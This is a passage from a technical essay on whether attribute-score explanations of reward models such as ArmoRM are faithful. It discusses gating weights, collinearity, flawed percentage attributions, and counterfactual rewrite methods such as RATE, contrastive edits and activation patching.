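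The demonstration converts ArmoRM's scores to HelpSteer's 0-to-4 scale by multiplying by 5 and subtracting 0.5, so one point on HelpSteer's scale is 0.2 on ArmoRM's. If a second list of synonyms scored one HelpSteer point higher on verbosity and the same on everything else, its reward would be 0.109 × 0.2 = 0.022 lower. That is at the low end of the 0.02 to 0.10 gaps that *reward-lens* found typical. To offset this, the second list would need to score 0.11 higher on code complexity or 0.28 higher on instruction following.

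The size of a coefficient also depends on the units of its score. If a developer multiplied the code-complexity score by 10 and divided its coefficient by 10, every reward and every contribution would stay the same, but the coefficient would no longer be among the three largest. ArmoRM's scores all come from ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1, but they still don't vary equally. A true-or-false safety label takes only the two extreme values, while most ratings of coherence are near the top of the scale. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of $\Delta r_i$ over many pairs of responses would give the typical size of its contribution, which is a fairer way to rank the attributes.

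### Why code complexity comes first

The code-complexity coefficient may be an error, because the gate is a neural network and could have generalised badly to this prompt. Too little training on ordinary prompts would be a poor explanation, though. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on roughly a million pairs. Only 50,000 of these came from CodeUltraFeedback, and 37,000 came from HelpSteer, the source of the synonyms prompt. If the code-complexity score had regularly favoured the wrong response on such prompts, training should have reduced its weight.

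The score may instead be a useful proxy. The code-complexity head scores any text, with or without code, and on ordinary prose it could track something people care about, such as how economical or sophisticated the text is. In that case the gate's use of the score is justified, and the head's name is wrong for this prompt, though it may be accurate for answers to programming tasks. Telling a reader that the response won on "code complexity" would still be misleading.

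The softmax might also explain why code complexity has the largest coefficient. On some prompts, people choose between responses almost arbitrarily. The Bradley-Terry loss is then smallest if the predicted probability stays near 50%, which requires a small difference in reward. The gate can't shrink all its weights at once, because they have to add up to 1, and the multiplier $\beta$ is the same for every prompt. But it can move weight to a score that hardly differs between the responses. One list of synonyms is often about as good as another, and code complexity might be such a score. The gate would then give it the largest coefficient because it adds almost nothing to the difference in reward.

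One could distinguish these cases by taking a few thousand prompts that don't involve code, setting the difference in code complexity to zero for every pair, and checking how often the reward is still higher for the response people chose. If accuracy falls, the score is a useful proxy. If it rises, the weight is an error. If nothing changes and the differences were already tiny, the gate is probably just assigning spare weight to the score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues print the coefficients without comment, and one prompt can't show how common the pattern is. My guess is that the score is a proxy on some prompts and only receives spare weight on others.

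### Why percentages fail

Percentages like the 40% for helpfulness and 60% for length in Wang, Xiong and colleagues' example make sense if every contribution has the same sign. If three attributes instead contribute +0.06, +0.03 and −0.05, the preferred response leads by 0.04, and dividing each contribution by this total gives 150%, 75% and −125%.

These percentages add up to 100%, but they aren't shares of a whole. They also depend heavily on the size of the lead. If the negative contribution had been −0.08, the lead would have been 0.01 and the percentages 600%, 300% and −800%, even though the two positive contributions were unchanged. In a tie, the percentages are undefined.

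Dividing by the sum of the absolute contributions, here 0.14, gives shares of 43%, 21% and 36%, which look more sensible. But these shares depend on how finely the attributes are divided. Combining the second and third attributes would give them a joint contribution of −0.02 and raise the first attribute's share from 43% to 75%. This matters for ArmoRM because several of its 19 attributes are near-duplicates that could reasonably be combined. Listing the signed contributions with their total avoids most of these problems.

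Another problem with the 40% and 60% is that percentages of a single response's score depend on where the scale starts. For example, if two attributes have equal weights and ratings of 4 and 0, ArmoRM's scale converts the ratings to 0.9 and 0.1, so the attributes account for 90% and 10% of the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, they would account for 100% and 0%. Comparing two responses avoids this problem because the starting point cancels out of $\Delta r_i$.

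ArmoRM's negative verbosity coefficient also prevents it from giving the diagnosis in the example. On the synonyms prompt, a higher verbosity score always contributes negatively to the reward, so length can only help a response win through the other scores. Suppose padding adds 0.05 to the reward by raising the helpfulness score and subtracts 0.02 through the verbosity score. If the response wins because of this padding, the decomposition will show it winning on helpfulness despite its length. This is a realistic worry because ArmoRM still clearly prefers detailed responses on RM-Bench, even with the penalty.

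### Different weights, same preferences

Take three pairs of responses and two attributes, helpfulness and correctness. One model has a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on correctness, and another has the reverse.

| Difference in helpfulness | Difference in correctness | Difference in reward, weights 0.7 and 0.1 | Difference in reward, weights 0.1 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.159 | 0.153 |
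| −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.081 | −0.087 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.047 |

The models agree on every pair, and their rewards never differ by more than 0.006. Their explanations have little in common. For the first pair, helpfulness accounts for 88% of the lead in one model and 13% in the other. (All the contributions to this pair are positive, so percentages are harmless.)

Moving an amount of weight $\delta$ from correctness to helpfulness changes the difference in reward by

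$$\delta\,(\Delta r_{\text{help}} - \Delta r_{\text{corr}}).$$

Here $\delta$ is 0.6 and the two score differences are always within 0.01 of each other, which gives the 0.006. Only pairs in which the two differences diverge help determine how to divide the weight. If one response were 0.10 better than the other on helpfulness and 0.10 worse on correctness, one model would score it 0.06 higher than the other response and the other model would score it 0.06 lower. Such pairs are rare when scores correlate as strongly as NVIDIA's helpfulness and correctness ratings do.

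Statisticians measure the problem with the variance inflation factor. In a linear regression on two predictors that correlate at $\rho$, the variance of each estimated weight is larger than it would be with uncorrelated predictors by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2 multiplies the variance of an estimated weight by 9.0. The standard error is therefore three times as large as it would be without the correlation, and estimating the weight with the same precision takes nine times as much data. For the correlation of 0.8525 in HelpSteer, which supplied ArmoRM's labels, the variance is multiplied by 3.7.

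These figures are only a rough guide to reward models. They come from ratings of individual responses, whereas the weights depend on differences between the scores of two responses. ArmoRM also has other attributes that overlap with these two, which would raise the factor. But a million pairs would be ample for estimating 19 fixed weights, because the variance would still be small after being multiplied by nine. Estimating the weights from ArmoRM's gate is harder, because the gate produces a different set for each prompt, and few training pairs closely resemble any one prompt.

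NVIDIA's weights may show the same ambiguity. The recommended weight on helpfulness is 41% of the weight on correctness for the 340B model and 81% for the 70B model. Both models learned from the same ratings, so people's priorities can't account for this difference. The heads of the two models may differ in quality, or many combinations of weights may have done almost equally well in the search.

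### The reply that these are the weights the model uses

A defender of the decomposition can answer that ArmoRM has only one set of weights for a given prompt, and that a model with weights of 0.1 and 0.7 is a different model, even if it usually agrees with ArmoRM. Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same kind of reply about attention weights. The reply is correct, though limited, because another model's existence doesn't change how ArmoRM's reward responds when a single score changes.

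The weights accurately describe the last step of the calculation. They are much weaker evidence of how much people care about each attribute, because other weights may have fit the data almost as well. They also don't show that removing an attribute would change the model's preferences. In the example above, setting the correctness weight to zero leaves all three preferences unchanged in both models, including the one where that weight was 0.7.

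Some conclusions about importance can still hold for groups of attributes. Helpfulness and correctness together contribute 0.159 to the first preference in one model and 0.153 in the other, so their joint contribution is stable even though the division between them is arbitrary. One could retrain ArmoRM's gate from several random starts and report contributions only for groups of attributes whose totals stay about the same. The explanation would be less specific, because citing "helpfulness and correctness" is close to saying that the response was better overall.

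### Whether fixed weights are easier to interpret

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ENCORE* that a single set of linear weights clearly shows the relative importance of attributes, which a gating network obscures. Their reward model has one head for each of ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people by race or gender. Meta's language model Llama3-70B-Instruct provided the labels by rating about 70,000 pairs of responses on each rule.

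They set the weights without any training. For each rule, they calculated the entropy $H_k$ of its ratings, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The weight on rule $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2,$$

so rules with more varied ratings get less weight. Li and colleagues chose this formula because, across the ten rules, entropy correlated at −0.93 with how accurately a rule picked the response that people preferred.

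The weights do not clearly measure importance. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have an entropy of zero and therefore the largest possible weight, but it would contribute nothing to any preference. If the ratings have five levels, its weight would be $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times that of a rule that used all five equally often. The formula also ignores overlap between rules. With ten rules of equal entropy, each has a weight of 10%, but listing the privacy rule a second time in different words would raise the total weight on privacy to 18%.

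Li and colleagues also prove that training with the Bradley-Terry loss keeps the weight of a "maximally entropic" rule near zero if it starts there. Their proof assumes that such a rule doesn't rate the better response higher, which is a different property from high entropy. Suppose a rule rates the two responses 2 and 1 in half of the pairs and 4 and 3 in the other half, always with the better response ahead. All four ratings are equally common, so the entropy is as high as it can be, yet the rule is right every time. The theorem supports the claim that an uninformative rule gets little weight. A small weight doesn't show that a rule is uninformative, because a highly informative rule can also get little weight if another rule duplicates it.

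Li and colleagues' criticism of gating networks is fair in one respect. Fixed weights can be read once and apply to every prompt, while nobody can predict ArmoRM's weights for a new prompt without running the gate. For a single preference, though, ArmoRM's reward is just as linear as theirs, and its contributions are just as easy to list. Li and colleagues have a stronger objection to choosing weights by searching on the benchmark used for testing, as NVIDIA did with RewardBench, because those weights partly reflect which prompts happen to be in the benchmark.

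### Verdicts that criterion scores do not explain

Language models that act as judges often grade responses on several criteria and then give an overall verdict, which need not follow from the grades. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduced schematic adherence, a measure of whether any weighting of the grades would recover the verdict.

They tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Each judge compared a model's response with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using five grades from much better to much worse. The instructions then asked the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task, and to give an overall verdict on the same five-grade scale. If $f_{ij}$ is the grade on criterion $j$ in comparison $i$ and $o_i$ is the verdict,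 the linear version of the measure fits

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

and reports $R^2$, the share of the variance in the verdicts that the fitted values account for. A second version adds the squares of the grades and the products of each pair. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two values of $R^2$.

| Judge | Linear $R^2$ | With squares and products |
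|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 |

The values run from about 0.10 to 0.74. These models are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, repeat the range and conclude that low values reflect departures from the rubric that no weighting of the criteria can capture. They treat the unexplained part as a bias and add noise to the judge's scores to limit the bias's influence.

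That conclusion is too strong, because the regression uses the same weights for all 500 queries, while the instructions told the judges to adapt their weights to the task. Imagine a judge that decides half of the queries purely on correctness and the other half purely on style. If the two grades are equally variable and correlate at $\rho$, the best prediction from the grades alone is their average, and

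$$R^2 = \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

If two uncorrelated criteria each decide half the queries, $R^2$ is 0.5, although every verdict follows exactly from the grades. Adding squares and products of the grades doesn't help, because they contain no information about which criterion decides a given query. With five uncorrelated criteria that each decide a fifth of the queries, $R^2$ falls to 0.20.

But task-specific weights probably don't explain most of the gap. Even this extreme case doesn't reach the values for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. If grades in individual comparisons are correlated that strongly, a judge's choice of criterion hardly matters, and the two-criterion formula gives an $R^2$ of at least 0.96. The correlations may be lower for individual comparisons than for grades averaged over many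 queries, so task-specific weights could still explain some of the gap. Fitting separate weights for different kinds of query would settle the question. The 2025 paper defines such a procedure in its appendix, but the values in the table come from a single set of weights.

The results could also be affected by how the software handled answers it couldn't extract a grade from, which it recorded as no preference. This happened in 0.06% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 8% to 40% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the setting. DeepSeek's failure rates are nearly identical across the five criteria, which suggests that extraction usually failed for the whole answer. If it failed for the verdict too, the software would record ties for both the grades and the verdict, so the failures alone would not lower adherence much.

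Criteria can explain an average very well even when they explain individual verdicts badly. When Feuer and colleagues turn the judgements into a ranking of models, the share of variance that the criteria account for rises to 99.8% in the linear version and 100% in the version with squares and products. They blame the ranking method for hiding the judges' inconsistency. Averaging over 500 queries would also cancel many errors in individual verdicts. And that second version has 21 coefficients, while each list contains only 10 to 12 models, so it would fit any single ranking perfectly whatever the data.

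A reward model that computes its reward from attribute scores cannot have this gap. If the weights are fixed, a regression of the reward on the scores recovers them and has an $R^2$ of exactly 1. For ArmoRM, a regression with one set of weights for all prompts would probably have an $R^2$ below 1, but only because the gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt. With each prompt's own weights, the scores determine the reward exactly.

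This doesn't make the reward model's explanation more faithful than the judge's. If both favour a confident tone, the judge can give two responses equal grades on all five criteria and still prefer the confident one, and a reader will notice that the grades don't support the verdict. ArmoRM's gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so two responses to the same prompt with equal scores on all 19 attributes always get equal rewards. A confident tone can therefore affect the preference only by changing an attribute score, and the decomposition will then list its effect under a name such as correctness.

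## Whether changing an attribute changes the reward as the scores imply

One can test whether a confident tone raises ArmoRM's correctness score by making a response more confident, leaving its facts unchanged, and scoring it again. Comparing the average rewards of existing confident and unconfident responses, though seemingly easier, would mix the effect of confidence with the effects of other differences, because confident responses may also be longer, better formatted and more often right.

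Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this comparison the naive method. Write $T = 1$ if a response has the attribute and $T = 0$ if it lacks it, with $n_1$ and $n_0$ responses of each kind. The naive estimate of the attribute's effect is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{T=1} R(x,y) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{T=0} R(x,y).$$

Suppose a reward model gives every long response a 1 and every short one a 0. If 80% of helpful responses are long but only 30% of unhelpful ones are, the naive estimate of helpfulness's effect, which is the difference in average reward between the two groups, is 0.5. The true effect is zero. Collecting more responses would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

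The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect, a term from medical trials:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y(1)) - R(x,y(0))\big].$$

Here $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are otherwise identical versions of the same response with and without the attribute. A dataset contains only one version of each response, so someone has to write the other.

### Rewriting a response twice

Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the missing versions. For length, they told it to make the answer longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else", but it also fixed typing errors, removed formatting code from film reviews, and made casual answers slightly more formal.

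In one of their published samples, GPT-4o changed more than the intended attribute, which is a trivial one, apparently whether a film review begins with a vowel. The original begins "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date", and ArmoRM gives it 0.064. GPT-4o's version begins with "Picture" but also corrects the spelling, and it scores 0.096. The opening vowel therefore may not explain the 0.032 difference, which is as large as many of ArmoRM's real preferences.

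RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) deals with this by having GPT-4o rewrite its own rewrite to restore the attribute. The second rewrite of the review begins with "Imagine" again, has the correct spelling, and scores 0.095. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of −0.001.

Write $\text{Re}_1(y)$ for a rewrite that gives response $y$ the attribute and $\text{Re}_0(y)$ for one that removes it. With the prompt left out of the notation, RATE's estimate for one response is

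$$\hat\tau(y) = \begin{cases} R\big(\text{Re}_1(\text{Re}_0(y))\big) - R\big(\text{Re}_0(y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute,} \\ R\big(\text{Re}_1(y)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}_0(\text{Re}_1(y))\big) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Neither line uses the original response's reward. Averaging over all responses estimates the ATE. Reber and colleagues also average separately over responses that had the attribute and responses that lacked it, because removing an attribute may not lower the reward as much as adding it raises the reward.

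The second rewrite can change the conclusion. In another sample, the question is why shaking one's limbs after a stretch feels good. ArmoRM gives the original answer 0.113, a longer rewrite 0.127, and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.138. Length seems to add 0.013 to the reward if we compare the original with the longer rewrite, but to subtract 0.011 if we compare the two rewrites.

The appendix contains eight more randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations, with their ArmoRM rewards. ArmoRM scores the longer version higher in all eight comparisons between an original and its first rewrite, by 0.019 on average. Between the two rewrites, it scores the longer version higher five times and the shorter one higher three times, with an average difference of 0.002. The paper doesn't report these averages, and eight answers are too few to establish the size of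 the effect, but they show that most of an apparent preference for length can come from the rewriter's other changes.

### When the unintended changes do not cancel

The proof that RATE is unbiased rests on two assumptions. Let $Z$ be everything about a response that rewriting leaves alone, such as its topic, and let $\xi$ be the incidental features that rewriting may change, such as punctuation. The first assumption is that the reward is a sum

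$$R = f(x, T, Z) + g(x, \xi),$$

so that the value of good punctuation doesn't depend on the attribute or the topic. The second is that every rewrite draws $\xi$ at random from the same distribution, whatever the original was like and whichever way GPT-4o is changing the attribute. Both rewrites then have the same expected value of $g$, which cancels out:

$$\big(f(x,1,Z) + \mathbb{E}[g]\big) - \big(f(x,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}[g]\big) = f(x,1,Z) - f(x,0,Z).$$

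An original has its own value of $g$, so comparing it with a rewrite leaves a difference.

The first assumption fails if, for example, the reward model gives longer responses higher scores when the text is tidy but not when it is messy. RATE would then measure how length affects the scores of text that GPT-4o has already tidied, which may differ from how it affects the scores of the original responses. The second assumption fails if GPT-4o adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. The bullet points would vary with length in both rewrites, and RATE would count their effect as an effect of length.

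The second rewrite might also leave the text slightly more polished than the first did. This would make the estimate too high for responses that originally had the attribute and too low by the same amount for the others. The two errors cancel in the overall average if the dataset has equal numbers of responses with and without the attribute.

Helpfulness is harder to test because a rewrite that makes a response less helpful may delete information. In one sample, the original response discusses treatments for anxiety, and ArmoRM gives it 0.164. The less helpful rewrite reads "There are pills and talking" and scores 0.047. GPT-4o was then asked to make that rewrite more helpful, and its response, which only requests more details about the pills, scores 0.040. RATE compares these two useless responses, so its estimate for this example is that helpfulness lowers the reward by 0.007.

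Seven of the eight published samples for helpfulness started from a helpful response. In three of them, the supposedly restored version scored below the unhelpful one, and in a fourth all three rewards were identical, probably because GPT-4o had left the text unchanged. GPT-4o rewrote the responses without the prompt, which Reber and colleagues acknowledge could be an issue for complex attributes like helpfulness. They also warn that safety-trained language models tend to avoid making a response less helpful.

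Correctness probably causes the same problem. If the first rewrite replaces a correct date with a wrong one, the second can restore the correct date only if GPT-4o knows it. RATE is therefore more convincing for length and tone than for the attributes that matter most in explaining a preference.

Some attributes don't apply to every response. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it eventually produced "annoyingly the same size". Changing the code complexity of a list of synonyms would be at least as hard.

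### What RATE found about ArmoRM

Reber and colleagues tested whether a correlation between length and sentiment would distort RATE's estimates of length's effect. They used a classifier of positive and negative film reviews as the reward model, because it is accurate enough that length should have almost no effect on its output. They made eleven datasets of about 9,000 reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate of length's effect grew with the correlation, while RATE's stayed near zero.

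They repeated the experiment with ArmoRM's reward on 5,148 HelpSteer responses, varying how strongly helpfulness correlated with complexity. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect rose with the correlation, while RATE's stayed nearly constant. This is weaker evidence than the film-review experiment because the true effect is unknown. An estimator with a constant error would also give constant estimates, and comparing originals with single rewrites gave nearly constant results too. RATE's estimate could be stable but too low, given how the rewriter handled helpfulness in the samples.

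The main experiments compared three reward models on film reviews, ELI5, HelpSteer and HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The attributes included length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, which supplied ArmoRM's backbone, showed a smaller preference for length under RATE than under the naive method, so its reputation for length bias may be partly undeserved. A model by NCSOFT, built to correct FsfairX's biases, removed the remaining preference for length but introduced a penalty for complexity. ArmoRM reduced the length bias without penalising complexity.

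This is a good result for ArmoRM. Its backbone is frozen, so the improvement over FsfairX must come from its heads, verbosity penalty or gate. ArmoRM's reward may rise with detail but change little with padding. That would reconcile this result with RM-Bench, where ArmoRM is 32 percentage points more accurate when the better response is the detailed one. RM-Bench varies how much detail a response contains, while RATE's rewrites are meant to add words without changing the content.

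However, Reber and colleagues recorded only ArmoRM's total reward, not the 19 scores behind it. A small effect on the total can hide large effects on individual scores, for instance if padding raises both the helpfulness and verbosity scores and their contributions to the total cancel out.

### Edits that reverse a preference

Rewriting can also be used to find changes that reverse a particular preference. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) have GPT-4o rewrite each response in a pair along 15 attributes: avoiding the question, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words, then edits around them to make the preferred response worse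 or the rejected one better.

An edited response is a counterfactual if it reverses the model's preference and a semifactual if the preference stays the same. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of pairs in which edits to that attribute reverse the preference.

Jiang and colleagues tested three small reward models that each output a single score, two with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 1.4 billion. On HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, the edits produced at least one reversal from each side for 80% of pairs, compared with 21% when GPT-4o made 15 unguided changes. The figures were 69% and 22% on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data, and 33% and 4% on HelpSteer2, whose responses are much longer.

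The flip rates reflected a known difference between the models. Of the three, only the second 0.4-billion-parameter model had trained on the harmlessness data. When GPT-4o made preferred responses in that dataset worse, this model was most sensitive to the attributes of harmlessness, avoiding the question, sensitivity and neutrality. Its ranking of the 15 attributes had Kendall correlations of 0.16 and 0.10 with the other two models' rankings, which had a correlation of 0.68 with each other.

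Individual examples also showed that models could agree for different reasons. In one pair, both 0.4-billion-parameter models correctly chose the response that declined to reveal who owned a phone number. One reversed its choice after edits to any of five attributes, including assertiveness and relevance, while the other, trained on harmlessness data, did so only after edits to sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the second model had better grounds for its preference. But in an example about betting on dog fights, that model gave the preferred response a higher reward after GPT-4o had made it disrespectful to the user. Two eight-billion-parameter reward models also gave higher rewards after disrespectful edits.

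A flip rate depends on both the effect of an edit and the size of the original lead. An edit that lowers the reward by 0.03 reverses a lead of 0.02 but not one of 0.10. GPT-4o may also make bigger edits for some attributes than for others, which would raise the flip rates for those attributes. No second rewrite cancels unintended improvements, although the low flip rates for unguided changes suggest that GPT-4o's usual polish doesn't cause most of the reversals.

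The instructions to GPT-4o can conflict, which is a more serious problem. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), which uses the same kind of edits to find reward models' failures, prints a template following Jiang and colleagues. Under this template, the rewriter must change only the named attribute but also make the rejected response better than its rival. These instructions conflict whenever the rejected response is worse in several ways. A rewriter that follows the second will improve general quality, and the resulting reversal in the reward model's preference will count as evidence about clarity or engagement.

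Jiang and colleagues point out that the named scores from models like ArmoRM don't explain why the model gives a response each score. Their own method doesn't explain this either, because it uses only the model's combined reward. It could easily do so if researchers recorded the separate scores for every edit.

### Edits with nothing left to chance

A fixed edit avoids the uncertainties of using a rewriter. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". The same answer followed both openings, so correctness stayed the same and only the expression of doubt changed.

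They argued that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five models they tested significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Adding the hedge only to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues then removed the direction that separates hedged from plain answers in the models' hidden states, as they had done for length. The penalty for hedging shrank in every model. The models also scored hedges more sensibly. They now preferred the plain versions on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and the hedged versions where they had ranked them wrongly.

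This is stronger evidence than most rewriting studies provide, since the edit is exact and removing the corresponding direction reduces the edit's effect. It is also relevant to the example of a confident tone, which clearly can affect a reward independently of correctness. ArmoRM was not one of the five models, and all five return a single score, so the experiment can't show which named score would reflect the effect. The method also doesn't extend to every attribute, since no fixed phrase makes a response more coherent, for example.

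### Contributions inside the network

*reward-lens* compares contributions with the effects of interventions directly, but for parts of the network instead of named attributes. ArmoRM's backbone has 32 layers, each with an attention step and a further processing step called an MLP. Each of these 64 components adds its output $z_k$ to a running total that becomes the final hidden state. Apart from a normalisation step, a linear reward head with weights $w$ therefore splits into parts:

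$$w^{\top}h = w^{\top}h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{64} w^{\top}z_k,$$

where $h_0$ is the starting representation of the text. The difference in $w^{\top}z_k$ between two responses is component $k$'s attribution. It is the same kind of quantity as an attribute's contribution, and the attributions have the same exact sum.

The intervention, activation patching, runs the model on the preferred response, replaces one component's output with that component's output on the rejected response, and recomputes the later layers. If attributions measured causal importance, the components with the largest attributions would also have the largest patching effects. The preprint tests this for ArmoRM and for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a single-score model, using Spearman's correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of the patching effects.

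| Pair from | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On average, attribution does not help predict patching effects in ArmoRM and is slightly misleading in Skywork. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs have the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but the first MLP has the largest patching effect (30.31).

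These results come from a single-author preprint that used one response pair per category. ArmoRM's average covers three pairs whose correlations differ in sign. The experiment also used the software's default in place of ArmoRM's real reward: the mean of the 19 heads' weights, which gives every attribute the same importance and leaves out the gate and the verbosity penalty.

Patching may exaggerate the disagreement. When two responses contain different words, the software copies the rejected response's outputs into the preferred response position by position. In the first layer, this gives many words the processed features of unrelated words, so all later layers work from garbled input. An effect several times larger than a typical Skywork preference (the average lead on helpfulness pairs was 6.4) may reflect this damage more than the component's normal role. The preprint includes a caveat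 that patching can produce unnatural activations.

The result doesn't carry over directly to attribute scores, either. The 64 components work in sequence, so changing an early one changes what later ones receive, whereas ArmoRM's 19 heads work side by side. Replacing the preferred response's correctness score with the rejected response's would lower the reward by exactly the contribution of correctness, because no other head reads that score. The same experiment on the heads would give a perfect correlation, and like the exact sum, this would be true whatever the heads were called. *reward-lens* does show that exact contributions can fail to predict effects when a change spreads through other parts, and a change to the text spreads this way because it alters the hidden state that all 19 heads read.

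Another experiment in the preprint shows that interventions inside a network can have misleading names too. The experiment derived directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs of texts and added them to the models' internal activations. In ArmoRM, adding either the "confidence" or the "hedging" direction raised the reward by 0.0063 per unit. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so if each direction represented only the concept it is named after, one should presumably have lowered the reward. The two directions may share a component, such as general quality, that raises the reward.

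### Changing each attribute and recording every head

The experiments so far supply all the parts of a direct test of ArmoRM's explanations. Take a response $y$, change only attribute $i$ to get $y^{(i)}$, and record the change in each of the 19 scores:

$$\Delta r_j^{(i)} = r_j\big(x, y^{(i)}\big) - r_j(x,y), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 19.$$

Averaging the change in each head's score over many edited responses gives a table with a row for each head and a column for each edited attribute. RATE can estimate the entries for length and tone by using a single head's score in place of the total reward.

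These changes, each multiplied by its effective coefficient $c_j(x)$, add up to the change in reward by construction. The explanation also implies that an attribute affects the reward through its own score, which would make the change in reward about $c_i(x)\,\Delta r_i^{(i)}$, and this prediction can be wrong.

Suppose someone corrects a wrong date and only four scores change. The numbers are invented.

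| Head | Effective coefficient | Change in score | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.0045 |
| Helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.0040 |
| Coherence | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
| Overall score | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| Total | | | 0.0195 |

The two versions differ only in the date, but a comparison of them would list 0.0045 under correctness, 23% of the difference in reward. A developer who relied on that figure would underestimate the value of fixing the error by a factor of more than four.

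Not everything outside the correctness row is leakage, since a response with the right date really is more helpful and better overall. To separate legitimate effects from leakage, raters who don't know which version is which could rate both on all the attributes, using the definitions behind ArmoRM's original labels. If $\Delta a_j^{(i)}$ is the change in the average rating on attribute $j$, rescaled to ArmoRM's units, a fairer prediction is

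$$\Delta R_{\text{predicted}} = \sum_{j} c_j(x)\,\Delta a_j^{(i)}.$$

Raters would probably raise helpfulness and the overall score after the correction and leave coherence unchanged. The 0.02 rise in the coherence score would then be leakage. Comparing only the predicted and observed totals would miss cases where one score changes too much and another too little, so the comparison has to cover each head as well.

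The ratings would also reveal bad edits. If a rewrite meant to change only correctness also raised the raters' coherence scores, the rewrite would be at least partly at fault. Replacing a single date, name or number by hand or from a list would be a safer way to change correctness than asking a language model for a less correct response. An edit that should have no effect, such as changing the opening vowel, would show how much the scores vary for no good reason.

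The computing would be cheap, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. In their eight ELI5 samples, the estimates for individual responses have a standard deviation of about 0.007. With 1,000 responses per attribute, the standard error of the average reward effect would therefore be roughly 0.0002, one hundredth of a small ArmoRM preference. Careful raters would cost far more than the rewrites, but they could work on a subset.

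None of these studies reports such a test. RATE and the contrastive explanations use only the total reward, and Fein and colleagues tested single-score models. *reward-lens* gives researchers access to each of ArmoRM's 19 heads, but its experiments don't measure how every head responds when an attribute of the text changes. The closest published evidence is the RM-Bench case study by Zhang and colleagues, which covers five heads of a different model and differences in content and style.

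The effect of padding on the helpfulness score would be an especially useful entry in the table, because it would show whether scoring on helpfulness alone could remove a length bias, as Wang, Xiong and colleagues hoped.

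## Designs meant to make the parts of a reward checkable

Nothing in ArmoRM's training stops padding from raising its helpfulness score. Since ArmoRM's release, several groups have proposed reward models, or ways of examining them, that should make the parts of a reward easier to check. Each proposal supports some of the five premises behind an explanation by attribute scores, but none of the experiments below changes one attribute in a text and records the effect on every score.

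### Predicting preferences through labelled concepts

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in ArmoRM: some of its attributes repeat each other, each dataset has labels for only a few of them, the backbone had already trained on preference data, and nobody evaluated the scores attribute by attribute. The paper's model is a concept bottleneck, and like ArmoRM it adds up its scores with weights that depend on the prompt.

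The ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. GPT-4o compared the two responses in every pair on all ten, so every concept has labels for every kind of prompt. The hidden states come from Llama 2 7B, which predates the UltraFeedback data used in the experiment. This design mainly supports premise 2, that each score measures its attribute, because one can check every score against labels on every pair. The list still contains near-duplicates, such as correctness and truthfulness.

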